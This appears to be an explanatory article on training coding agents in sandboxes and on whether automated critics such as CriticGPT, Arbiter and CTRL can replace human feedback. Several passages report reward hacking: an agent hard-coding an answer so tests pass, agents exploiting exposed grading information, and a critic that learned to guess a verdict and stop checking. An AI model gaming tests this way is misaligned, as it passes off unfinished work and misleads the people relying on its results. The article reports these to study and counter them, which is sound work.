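# Can automated critics replace human feedback when training agents in executable environments?

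## Agents, executable environments and the sources of feedback

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions and reading the results. For example, it types a command, reads the output and chooses the next command. An executable environment is the computer system in which those actions run, such as a container with a copy of a software project or a virtual desktop with a browser. Running the actions has effects that a program can record and check, such as changed files, passed or failed tests, and error messages.

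Developers train agents by letting them attempt tasks in executable environments and adjusting the model according to how well each attempt went. Someone or something has to judge the attempts. For the first chat assistants it was mostly people, who compared pairs of answers and marked the better one. Judging agents takes more work, since one attempt at a programming task can involve hundreds of commands, and a person has to read the resulting code and often run it. Developers therefore hand more and more of the work to automated critics, a loose term for any system that evaluates what an agent did, whether it produces a score, a verdict or a paragraph of advice. How far these critics can replace people depends on which part of the people's work they take over, and the parts are easiest to see in a single task.

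### A bug fix from start to finish

Suppose a user files an issue about an ordinary bug in a small Python library that converts written durations into seconds. `parse_duration("1h30m")` returns 3600 instead of 5400 because the function stops after reading the first unit.

The agent gets the text of the issue and a sandbox, an isolated container with the repository as it was before anyone fixed the bug. The agent has few tools. *DeepSWE Preview*, the model card of an openly released coding agent, lists four: run a shell command, search the files, edit a file, and submit. The agent learns about the state of the machine only from what the tools print, including error output.

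In a good attempt, the agent searches for the function, opens the file and runs a one-line script, which prints 3600 and confirms the bug. The script's exit code, the number a program passes to the operating system when it ends, is 0, meaning "no error", because the script didn't crash. The agent rewrites the function to loop over every unit in the string, and the script now prints 5400. It then runs the project's test suite, and one of the 42 tests fails. The old function raised an error on invalid strings such as "5x", but the new one finds no units in "5x" and returns 0. The agent reads the failure message, adds a check for unknown units, reruns the suite, passes all 42 tests and submits.

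The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, from the issue through every command and output to the final state of the files. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a service that supplies sandboxes to production training runs, describes the usual way to grade an attempt. The training program extracts the agent's patch (the difference between the files now and the files at the start), applies it in a separate sandbox with the same starting image, and runs the tests there. DeepSWE used a selection of two kinds of tests: those that fail because of the original bug, and those that already passed and should still pass. A patch scored 1 if it passed all the selected tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. The official evaluation allows 30 minutes, so a correct but slow patch can score 0 in training and still pass the official evaluation.

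That 1 or 0 is the outcome reward, a number that scores the whole trajectory by its result. The program that produces it, called a verifier, checks whether the agent completed the task.

### The signals and their blind spots

The outcome reward is a small part of the feedback available from the attempt. The sandbox also generated exit codes, error text and timings. Another model could score the trajectory or comment on it, and people could respond to the patch in several ways.

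| Signal | Cost | Delay | Density | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit code | Almost nothing | None | One number per command | A script that prints a wrong answer still exits with 0 |
| Error trace | Almost nothing | None | Several lines per crash | Shows where the program stopped, which may be far from the mistake |
| Test results | Someone writes the tests; then machine time | Seconds to minutes | One result per test, often reduced to one bit per attempt | Any behaviour without a test |
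| Running time | Almost nothing | None | One number per run | Fast code can be wrong; machine load adds noise |
| Reward model's score | Labelled examples and training, then one model call | Seconds | Usually one number per attempt | Work unlike the training examples |
| LLM judge's verdict | One or more model calls | Seconds to minutes | One verdict, or one per criterion | Faults that leave no mark in the record it reads |
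| Textual critique | One longer model call | Seconds to minutes | Several sentences, sometimes about a single line | Fluent advice can be wrong, or useless to this agent |
| Human preference | Minutes of skilled reading per pair | Days or weeks, in batches | One bit per pair | Both patches may be bad |
| Human correction | A person's attention during the run | Minutes | A few per session, very specific | Mistakes the person does not notice |
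| Human edit | None extra, if the person is working on the code anyway | Minutes to days | Many lines | Repairs, matters of taste and changes of plan look alike |
| Human rating | A click | End of the session | One number, from the few who bother | The reason |
| Merge decision | A maintainer's review | Hours to weeks | One bit per patch | A refusal may reflect the project's priorities and not the patch |

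"Almost nothing" in the cost column assumes that the attempt has already run, and running attempts takes most of the time and computing. *PEARL* (2026) reports an experiment with a small open model on software tasks in which collecting the attempts took 81.8% of the total running time, even with four times as many graphics processors as the training itself. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), which trains coding agents inside their ordinary working software, the agent's own run likewise takes most of the time in a single trial, and the final check adds little on average, though it is occasionally very slow. For DeepSWE, according to the cloud company Together AI, each round of training started 512 containers at once, for 64 tasks with eight attempts each. A developer who keeps only a pass or fail result from each of those 512 attempts discards a lot of useful information. Much of the economic case for critics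 is that they can use that information with one more model call per attempt, which adds little to the computing the attempt already required.

The table also shows how much information is lost before training begins. In the duration example, the test run identified the one behaviour that had broken and printed a message about it, but an outcome reward would have reduced this to a 0. The SDPO method, by contrast, trains on the error text itself. Human feedback is slower than test results and often no denser, but some of it contains information that isn't in the sandbox. For example, a maintainer who knows that the project is about to delete a function may reject a patch to it even if the patch passes every test.

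### From human labels to tests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of simulated robots and video games and trained a model to predict their choices. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's development from there through text continuation and summarization to the instruction-following assistants of 2022. The method has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on human demonstrations. Then annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers train a reward model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance of preferring either answer, and a two-point lead corresponds to about an 88%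 chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. People supply the demonstrations and comparisons, and the reward model then scores many thousands of answers in their place.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, substituted a model for people one stage earlier. The model criticized and rewrote its own answers using a short written list of principles, and a model instead of annotators compared pairs of answers for harmlessness. People still wrote the principles and supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The next change came from mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. DeepSeek-R1 showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning on checkable answers could produce strong mathematical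 reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes another advantage of fixed rules. A learned reward model is reliable only near the examples it learned from, which is one reason for the penalty on drifting. A rule that compares a final answer with the known one does not have this limit, so developers can drop the penalty. A test suite is also a fixed rule, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

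### Learning from one number

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, or more exactly to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, reduces the training step to a product of two terms. The first is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make an action more likely, and the second is a number for how good the action was. The step makes the action more likely if that number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

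The raw reward is a poor choice for that number, because a reward of 1 on a task the model always solves gives no new information. Training uses the advantage instead, which is the attempt's reward minus the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model tries the same task several times and the group's average reward is used as the expected reward. Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the duration bug.

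| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus the mean of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the loop, runs the test suite, repairs the handling of "5x", submits | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rewrites the loop, submits without running the suite | 0 | -0.25 |
| Changes the function that prints durations instead | 0 | -0.25 |
| Uses up its turns installing packages | 0 | -0.25 |

Training then makes the successful attempt more likely and each failure less likely, with a third of the strength for each failure. The original formula also divides these figures by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43, which gives advantages of 1.73 and -0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this division gives extra weight to tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out, so the advantages stay at 0.75 and -0.25.

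If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed. For a task that the model solves with probability p, the attempts in a group of G independent attempts all succeed or all fail with probability p^G + (1 - p)^G. If an agent fixes a bug one time in ten, it therefore learns nothing from about 66% of groups of four and 43% of groups of eight. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied the formula to the recorded success rates of 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated that 44% of groups would provide no learning signal at the common group size of eight. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the strength of the update depends on the group's standard deviation in GRPO and on the square of that deviation in Dr. GRPO, so an evenly split group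 counts most under either formula.

Retrying a bug fix takes much more computing than retrying a mathematics problem. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, describe software-engineering training as spending much of its computing on groups of attempts that nearly all pass or nearly all fail. The standard remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard groups where every attempt gets the same result and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. For an agent, this means throwing away finished trajectories. Zhu and colleagues instead start new attempts at a mostly failing task from partway through a successful attempt, which brings the pass rate closer to half. This isn't possible for a task the agent has never solved, because there is no successful attempt to start from. A critic could in principle help there, since it may be able to rank the failed attempts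 or explain them.

GRPO also gives every token the model wrote in an attempt the same advantage. In the duration example, the attempt that skipped the test suite found the right file, reproduced the bug and wrote the right loop. Its one mistake was submitting too early, but the update makes the useful steps slightly less likely along with the mistake. The successful attempt contains nearly the same useful steps and makes them more likely again, so they should become more likely overall across many groups, but this takes a lot of attempts. The attempt that was one test run away from a correct fix also gets the same advantage, -0.25, as the one that spent its time installing packages, although a human reviewer would be unlikely to confuse the two.

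### Several things called a critic

In the older literature on reinforcement learning, "critic" has a narrow meaning. It is a value function, a model that looks at an unfinished attempt and predicts the reward still to come. Say, with invented numbers, that a value function puts the chance of success on the duration bug at 0.25 at the outset, 0.40 once the agent has reproduced the bug and 0.50 once the loop is right. If the agent then submits without running the suite, the attempt ends with a reward of 0, and the drop of 0.50 falls on the decision to submit. If it runs the suite and sees the failure, the estimate might rise to 0.80, then to 0.95 with the repair and to 1 at the end. The changes in the good attempt add up to 0.75 and those in the bad one to -0.25, the very figures that GRPO attached to every token alike. The value function breaks them down by step. (In practice trainers blend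 the changes over many steps, because the predictions are noisy.)

Shen and colleagues stress the difference between a reward model, which scores a complete answer, and a value function, which estimates future reward from a partial one. An LLM judge does much the same job as a reward model but needs no special training. It is a general language model prompted for a verdict or score, usually against written criteria. Some critics give written feedback. *CAST* (2026) trains one to produce, for each action of a tool-using agent, a rationale and a label for whether the action was right. A critique of the hasty attempt at the duration bug might read "the new loop accepts '5x'; run the existing tests before submitting", which gives the agent much more information than the number -0.25. These categories overlap, since many judges also explain their verdicts.

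GRPO became popular partly because it removes the value function, which has to be about as large as the policy and so roughly doubles the memory needed. Long agent tasks have brought the value function back into use. GLM-5.2, a large open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was trained with one. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, whose two lead authors developed it as interns at Z.ai. Their main objection to GRPO is that a group cannot enter training until its slowest attempt has finished, and by then the policy has changed and the faster attempts are out of date. Their method takes one attempt per task and uses the value function to estimate the expected reward. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the tasks ran so long that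 the team cut attempts into pieces, which are hard to average.

With the value function, a smaller model that Hou and colleagues trained improved from 23.0% to 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. With a stabilized GRPO it reached 27.0%, or about 14 fewer bugs fixed. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the method at the retailer JD.com without the large pretrained value model it relies on. On mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, their version trailed GRPO by 6.0 percentage points after 100 training steps and led by 1.4 after 500. On problems without tools, GRPO was still ahead at the end of training. For the first few dozen steps, the new value function predicted less accurately than always guessing the average, and the policy was learning from those inaccurate predictions.

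A value function can be checked without asking anyone's opinion. *FOCUS* (2026), for example, compares its critic's predictions with the average result of 16 continuations from the same point. But a value function learns from the outcome reward, so if the tests accept bad patches, it will learn to predict success for them, and its predictions will still match the test results. It spreads an existing judgement over the steps of an attempt without adding to it. Only the verifiers, reward models, judges and critique writers that produce the judgement could replace people.

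### Four jobs in human feedback

When an experienced programmer reviews the agent's patch, she does several jobs at once, and they are not equally easy to automate.

Someone has to decide what counts as success before any grading can happen. The issue specified that "1h30m" should give 5400 but did not mention "5x". The agent had to preserve the error for "5x" only because a maintainer had once decided that unknown units should raise one and had written a test for it. No test covers whether "1h 30m", with a space, should work too, and running the code cannot settle it, because the answer depends on what the library's users and maintainers want. A model will often guess well, but someone must have the authority to decide.

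Tests, where they exist, are an easy way to check whether an attempt met the standard. Reward models and LLM judges extend these checks to work that tests cover badly or not at all.

Explaining a failure is another separate task. For the attempt that broke "5x", the test suite's failure message gives part of the explanation, since it shows which behaviour changed. For the attempt that edited the wrong function, the test output shows only that the answer is still 3600, and someone has to work out from the trajectory that the agent misread the code. Written critiques can help most with this kind of explanation, which a test suite is least able to provide.

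The tests that produce the reward also need checking. Suppose an agent adds a line that returns 5400 whenever the input is exactly "1h30m". If the tests contain no other compound duration, the patch earns a reward of 1, and training makes the trick more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the measured reward goes up without the agent doing the intended work. *LEGO-RL* reports agents taking shortcuts that exposed grading information, and also broken environments in which the reward did not depend on what the agent did. To address these problems, it hides the repository's history during the attempt, controls network access from a component that the agent cannot modify, and packs everything the tests need into the sandbox image.

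## People and models explaining faults in code: self-repair and CriticGPT

In 2023, researchers began comparing how well people and language models explain faults in code, using programs much shorter than a software project. Two of these comparisons seem to contradict each other. In one, from 2023, human programmers' explanations led to far more successful repairs than GPT-4's explanations of the same faults. In the other, from 2024, raters preferred critiques written by CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, to those written by paid reviewers. Both experiments used versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old, and work from 2026 supports some of their conclusions and overturns others.

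### Repairing a program or starting again

Self-repair is a loop in which a model writes a program, is given the results of the failed tests, explains the fault and writes a corrected version. Models usually solve more problems with the loop, but it gives them extra attempts, which help even without feedback.

A fair test of self-repair compares it with spending the same budget on fresh attempts. Suppose a model fixes the duration bug in 30% of its attempts. When an attempt fails, the model sees the test output and gets one chance to repair the program, which raises its success rate to 50%. Without any feedback, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 51% of the time (1 - 0.7²). Repair fixes 20 of every 70 failed attempts, or 29%, slightly below the 30% success rate of a fresh attempt.

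*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) tests whether Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do better by repairing their failed programs than by writing new ones. The researchers used short Python exercises that come with tests. These were the hand-written problems in HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, which range from introductory to competition level. The model first wrote several programs for a problem. If they all failed, it received the error message for each, or an input on which the output was wrong, and wrote a short explanation and a repaired program. The researchers counted both first drafts and repairs, and compared the success rate with that of an equal number of fresh programs.

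The gains from repair were small and depended on how the model divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. With ten first drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's success rate on APPS was 1.05 times its rate with 20 fresh programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times the rate for 22 fresh programs, slightly worse than starting again. GPT-4's best setting gained 8%. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS as a whole, but up to 34% on the competition problems. Varied first drafts helped more than repeated repairs of any one draft, probably because they raised the chance that at least one was close to correct. It was also hard to predict where repair would help, since a problem that is easy to repair tends to be easy to solve from scratch.

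*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tries to separate the value of feedback from the effect of showing a model its own failed program. Verma gave small open models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. Depending on the condition, the model saw only the original task, its failed program with a notice that it was wrong, or its failed program with the test output. The smallest Qwen model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first attempt. Retries raised this to 74.9% when the model saw only the task, and to 68.8% when it saw its failed program with either the notice or the test output. For this model, the test output therefore added nothing over the notice, and the 12.2-point gain over a single attempt is not evidence that it helped.

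Verma's explanation is anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a near-identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. Anchoring hurt performance less as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the conditions did not differ significantly.

Larger models seem to benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave models five attempts at each HumanEval problem. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with repair and 90.9% with fresh attempts, and repair used less than half as many tokens. Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, Qwen3 32B did equally well either way, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better with fresh attempts. The differences amount to four to six problems out of 164, and the fresh attempts used random sampling while the repairs did not, so the evidence is suggestive at best.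 The 2023 verdict on self-repair therefore probably no longer applies to capable models. Its main remaining value is methodological, because a gain from feedback means little until it is compared with the same number of uninformed attempts.

Arimbur also found that models repaired about 77% of programs that had crashed on an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name is nearly the whole explanation, but when a program gives a wrong answer, the model has to find the mistake itself. This fits a 2023 finding by Jie Huang and colleagues, which Arimbur cites, that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

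### Explanations from people and from stronger models

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the explanation was the weak step in the loop. To test this, they kept the model that wrote the repairs and replaced the one that wrote the explanations. Code Llama repaired its programs with explanations from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with explanations from GPT-4. Every such pair beat both ordinary self-repair and fresh attempts, at every budget. The weaker models could evidently carry out repairs that they could not work out for themselves. (An explanation from a stronger model can contain much of the solution, so part of the gain may simply be the stronger model solving the problem indirectly.)

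No model stronger than GPT-4 was available, so the researchers recruited 16 people to explain the faults in its code. For each of 40 GPT-4 programs that had failed their tests, two participants explained the fault, giving 80 human explanations. For comparison, the researchers took two of GPT-4's own explanations per program. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs from each explanation.

| Difficulty of the problem | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed, human explanation |
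|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

Human explanations raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.5 on the introductory problems and 4 on the competition problems. Only two of the 80 human explanations contained pseudocode or a block of Python, so people were not just handing over the corrected code. The researchers judged 7 of the human explanations to be plainly wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's. People also said they were unsure in 7 explanations, while GPT-4 never did, and an agent can't tell that it should ignore a diagnosis that is confident but wrong.

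The sample is small, and the researchers did not record how long people took, so we don't know how much work the better explanations required. The experiment also tested only whether explanations help the model repair the program at hand, whereas training has to improve how the model does later, on new tasks, without explanations.

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, did test training, using both human and model feedback. They began with tasks that a 6-billion-parameter model called CodeGen-Mono had failed in all 30 attempts. For each task, annotators picked one failed program, explained what was wrong with it and how to fix it, and wrote a repaired version. The researchers used 44 of these examples to train a second copy of CodeGen-Mono to turn a failed program and a human explanation into a repair. This repair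 model produced at least one program that passed the tests for 78 of 128 further tasks. Finally, the researchers trained the original model on those 78 programs, without the explanations, and tested it on 100 tasks.

For the version with model feedback, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, wrote the explanations and also the repairs.

| Training material | Success rate for a single attempt |
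|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26% |
| The benchmark's own correct solutions | 22% |
| InstructGPT's repairs from its own feedback, with one example in its prompt | 19% |
| The same, with two examples in its prompt | 25% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% |
| Repairs by the trained repair model from human feedback | 36% |

Human feedback improved the model by ten points, while training on InstructGPT's material made it slightly worse. Adding more of InstructGPT's feedback helped a little, but the results never matched those from human feedback. A sample of 50 explanations from each source shows why. Of InstructGPT's comments, 14% identified nothing to correct in a program that had failed, and 8% were irrelevant to the program. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT's.

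The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations, though. A specially trained model wrote the repairs in the human-feedback arm and InstructGPT wrote them in the other, so the repairs may differ for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The benchmark's own solutions, although correct, did badly as training material, and Chen and colleagues suspect this was because their style was too far from the model's own. Each human-written example, with its explanation and repair, took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average, or about $4,500 for the 195 that the researchers kept. They expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow as models improved.

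### Training CriticGPT on inserted bugs

If a human rater misses a bug in ChatGPT's code and gives the code a good rating, training makes the bug more likely. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques to help human evaluators. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this to code from ChatGPT's real training data, using a larger model, CriticGPT, that learned from human preferences. CriticGPT was given a question and an answer and wrote comments on quoted lines of the code, without running anything.

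Rating critiques is hard when nobody knows what is wrong with the code. A rater may be unable to check an obscure claim or may not notice that a critique has missed the main problem. OpenAI therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. In the duration function, for example, the bug could be a loop that drops the last unit of a long string. The contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to make the bug harder to find if the critic caught it in all three tries.

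The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered program, including three by models. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it had caught the inserted bug, missed anything serious or invented a problem, and also gave it an overall score. OpenAI then trained the critic with standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model trained on the overall rankings. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse, perhaps because raters agreed less often about critiques of ordinary code, which made the reward model's training data noisier.

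At inference time, CriticGPT also generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage the critique commented on. A larger bonus produced longer lists of problems.

### CriticGPT and the paid reviewers

The human critiques came from the same pool of contractors who rated answers for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Other contractors compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

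On inserted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and the models caught many more of the bugs than people did. But CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind, so errors that ChatGPT made naturally are a fairer test. For these errors, some accounts of the paper give 63% as the rate at which raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones, and others give it as the rate at which they preferred them to ChatGPT's. The two rates are almost the same in the paper's summary of preference rates, so both accounts are approximately right.

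| Comparison on naturally occurring errors | Preference for the one named first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT and a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT and ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT and a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |

The 63% in the paper's abstract comes from the comparison with people. The intervals are about half as wide as the usual 95% intervals, which would still lie above 50%. A human rater had already noticed each of the "natural" errors once, which should if anything have made them easier for people. The test did not include errors that nobody had noticed.

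McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why they did worse. Mostly, the reviewers had written fewer comments. They were also unfamiliar with particular libraries, and some of the inserted bugs were hard to see. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the models, but the reviewers in the study were the people whose judgements were used to train ChatGPT.

CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, although less often than ChatGPT. The paper shows these rates only in charts and calls the absolute rate "still quite high". Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. OpenAI could use the bonus in the search to balance catching real bugs against reporting imaginary ones, but did not know which balance would be best for training.

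Contractors who worked with CriticGPT found its comments already filled in on their form. They kept many, deleted many and only occasionally added their own. The resulting critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques but were no more complete, so the contractors helped mainly by deleting bad comments. Critiques from CriticGPT, with or without a human editor, were preferred over those of unaided people at about the same rate.

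CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. Contractors then reviewed the answers it had flagged, with its critiques, and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison isn't quite even, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

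Contractors saw two programs for a hard competition problem, one correct and one faulty, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running them. Giving them a critique of each program made no significant difference to their accuracy.

OpenAI also returned to the 2022 work's question of whether a model that can recognize a poor answer can explain what is wrong with it. The team trained separate models to classify code as altered or intact. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critique from one model can therefore be useful even when another model misjudges the code.

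This result contradicts the 2023 one less than it seems to, because the tasks and measures differed. Olausson and colleagues gave people programs that had already failed, asked them to explain why, and counted the repairs that worked. OpenAI's reviewers had to find the faults first, and were judged on whether raters liked the critique or saw the bug in it. Also, GPT-4 was only prompted in the 2023 study, whereas CriticGPT was trained on months of human ratings. A model could well notice more faults than a hurried reviewer and still explain a difficult one less accurately than a careful programmer. Neither experiment trained an agent on the feedback. OpenAI assumed that catching more bugs would give better training data, and noted that critics could also introduce consistent errors.

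### Review comments in working software projects

CriticGPT read short, self-contained answers. AI reviewers now comment on changes to large projects, and developers can accept or ignore their comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, collected 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. They used a language model to sort the comments by type and checked a sample by hand.

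More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. Human reviewers did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code, they were trying to understand the change, with questions such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" In another 4% to 6%, they shared knowledge about the project, such as where to find an existing setup to copy. A reviewer who asks why a change exists may be questioning its goal rather than its code, and the AI reviewers rarely asked such questions.

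Some comments contained replacement code that the author could apply directly. Developers adopted 56.5% of such suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. The different mix of topics doesn't explain the gap, which was nearly as wide for defects alone (53.7% and 16.7%). But the AI reviewers made far more suggestions (88,011 compared with 25,673), so developers adopted about as many from them (14,600) as from people (14,500).

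Zhong and colleagues also looked at 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. The suggestion was incorrect in 28.7% of cases, and in 16.4% it was unnecessary or the code already dealt with the issue. These look like the false alarms of 2024 in a new setting. In 24.0% of cases, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. The adoption rate counts these cases as failures, although the AI reviewer may have found a real fault and proposed the wrong fix.

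Adoption is an imperfect measure of quality in other ways. A human reviewer is often a maintainer who can refuse to merge the change, which gives the author a reason to comply, while a bot can be ignored without consequence. Some comments from human accounts may also have come from AI tools. Still, the 2024 finding that critics produce many useful comments along with many bad ones, which people have to sort, seems to hold in everyday use. Sorting takes human time, and more suggestions take longer to sort.

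### Verdicts, diagnoses and counterexamples

One way to reduce false alarms is to require the critic to give evidence that can be checked. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Arbiter for competitive programming. Arbiter receives a problem and one program, without the official tests or a correct solution, and can run its own experiments in a sandbox. It returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it flags a possible fault, a short script that generates an input on which the program should fail. A separate judge can check the claim by running the program on that input.

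Arbiter needed no human ratings of its critiques. Another critic, Caddie, learns from whether its advice leads to success. In an early version of Arbiter, the reward depended only on the verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, the critic learned to guess "faulty" and almost stopped running experiments. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on new programs stayed below 58%. In the final version, the critic earned three quarters of the maximum reward on a faulty program by producing a valid input that broke it. The written diagnosis didn't affect the reward, except for a small penalty if it was too long.

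Deng and colleagues then compared kinds of feedback on failed programs. Two open models received the same starting programs for problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad and revised and resubmitted them up to eight times. The scores below count the best resubmission and are averages out of 100 for the 12 hardest problems.

| Feedback on each revision | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
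| Starting programs, before any revision | 9.5 | 12.8 |
| None, only the previous program | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 17.4 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and counterexample script | 13.4 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 20.1 | 39.1 |
| All three from Arbiter | 19.3 | 38.3 |

The written diagnosis helped more than the official result or the counterexample. It beat the counterexample in ten of twelve comparisons across both models, three levels of difficulty and two submission limits. But the counterexample was at a disadvantage, because Arbiter supplied one in only 27% of its reviews of GPT-OSS-120B's programs and 51% of its reviews of Qwen's, and the model received the script that generates the input instead of the input itself. Arbiter's reviews also used extra computing that the official verdict did not require, so this isn't the equal-budget test that Olausson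 and colleagues called for. The results still support their view that the explanation is the valuable part of the loop, and a fairly small open model can now supply a useful one.

Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses, including many for correct programs, and judged 83.0% to be right. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a bug in a failed program, 82.2% pointed to the faulty code and 54.0% also described how it should behave. Arbiter still raised false alarms, as 37 of the 65 wrong diagnoses reported a bug in a program with full marks and had no working counterexample. The experiment included no human diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether people still explain faults better than the best models do.

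The 2024 failure on competition code now looks out of date. Deng and colleagues also tested critics on 1,046 faulty programs, each of which had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke it. GPT-5.5, working without tools, produced a breaking input for 77% of them. The set contains no correct programs, so the test measures how well critics find faults but not how often they raise false alarms. Arbiter also broke some programs that had received full marks on the official Olympiad tests. One solved the main problem correctly, then ran an unnecessary loop whose length grew with the square of the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time.

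People still supplied the standard for judging whether Arbiter's claims were true. The Olympiad publishes its tests and solutions but no program that checks whether a new input is legal. Without one, a critic could "break" a program with an input that the problem forbids, so experienced programmers had to write a checker for each of the benchmark's 39 problems.

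## Caddie: a critic trained on whether its advice leads to success

CriticGPT learned from months of contractors' ratings, and raters can prefer a critique that wouldn't help anyone fix the program. Another way to train a critic is to give its critique to a model, let the model act on it, and check the result. Training then makes the critiques that led to good results more likely. If a program can check the result, nobody has to read the critiques.

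### Scoring a critique by the repair that follows

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to competition programming. Their method, CTRL, trains a critic to help a fixed model, Qwen2.5-Coder, correct its programs. The critic starts as a copy of the same model. Given a problem and a program, it writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The fixed model then revises the program, and the critic's reward is 1 if the revision passes all the unit tests and 0 if it doesn't.

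Few of an untrained model's critiques lead to a successful repair, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore began by running the programs and giving the model hints based on the results, such as the expected and actual output of a failed test. The model wrote critiques using these hints, and the researchers trained the critic to produce the same critiques without the hints. They then applied reinforcement learning, using GRPO with groups of eight critiques.

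They tested the critic on CodeContests, a set of difficult contest problems. The percentages below are shares of all programs, after one revision.

| Feedback | Correct after revision | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
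| Critic after the first stage of training | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

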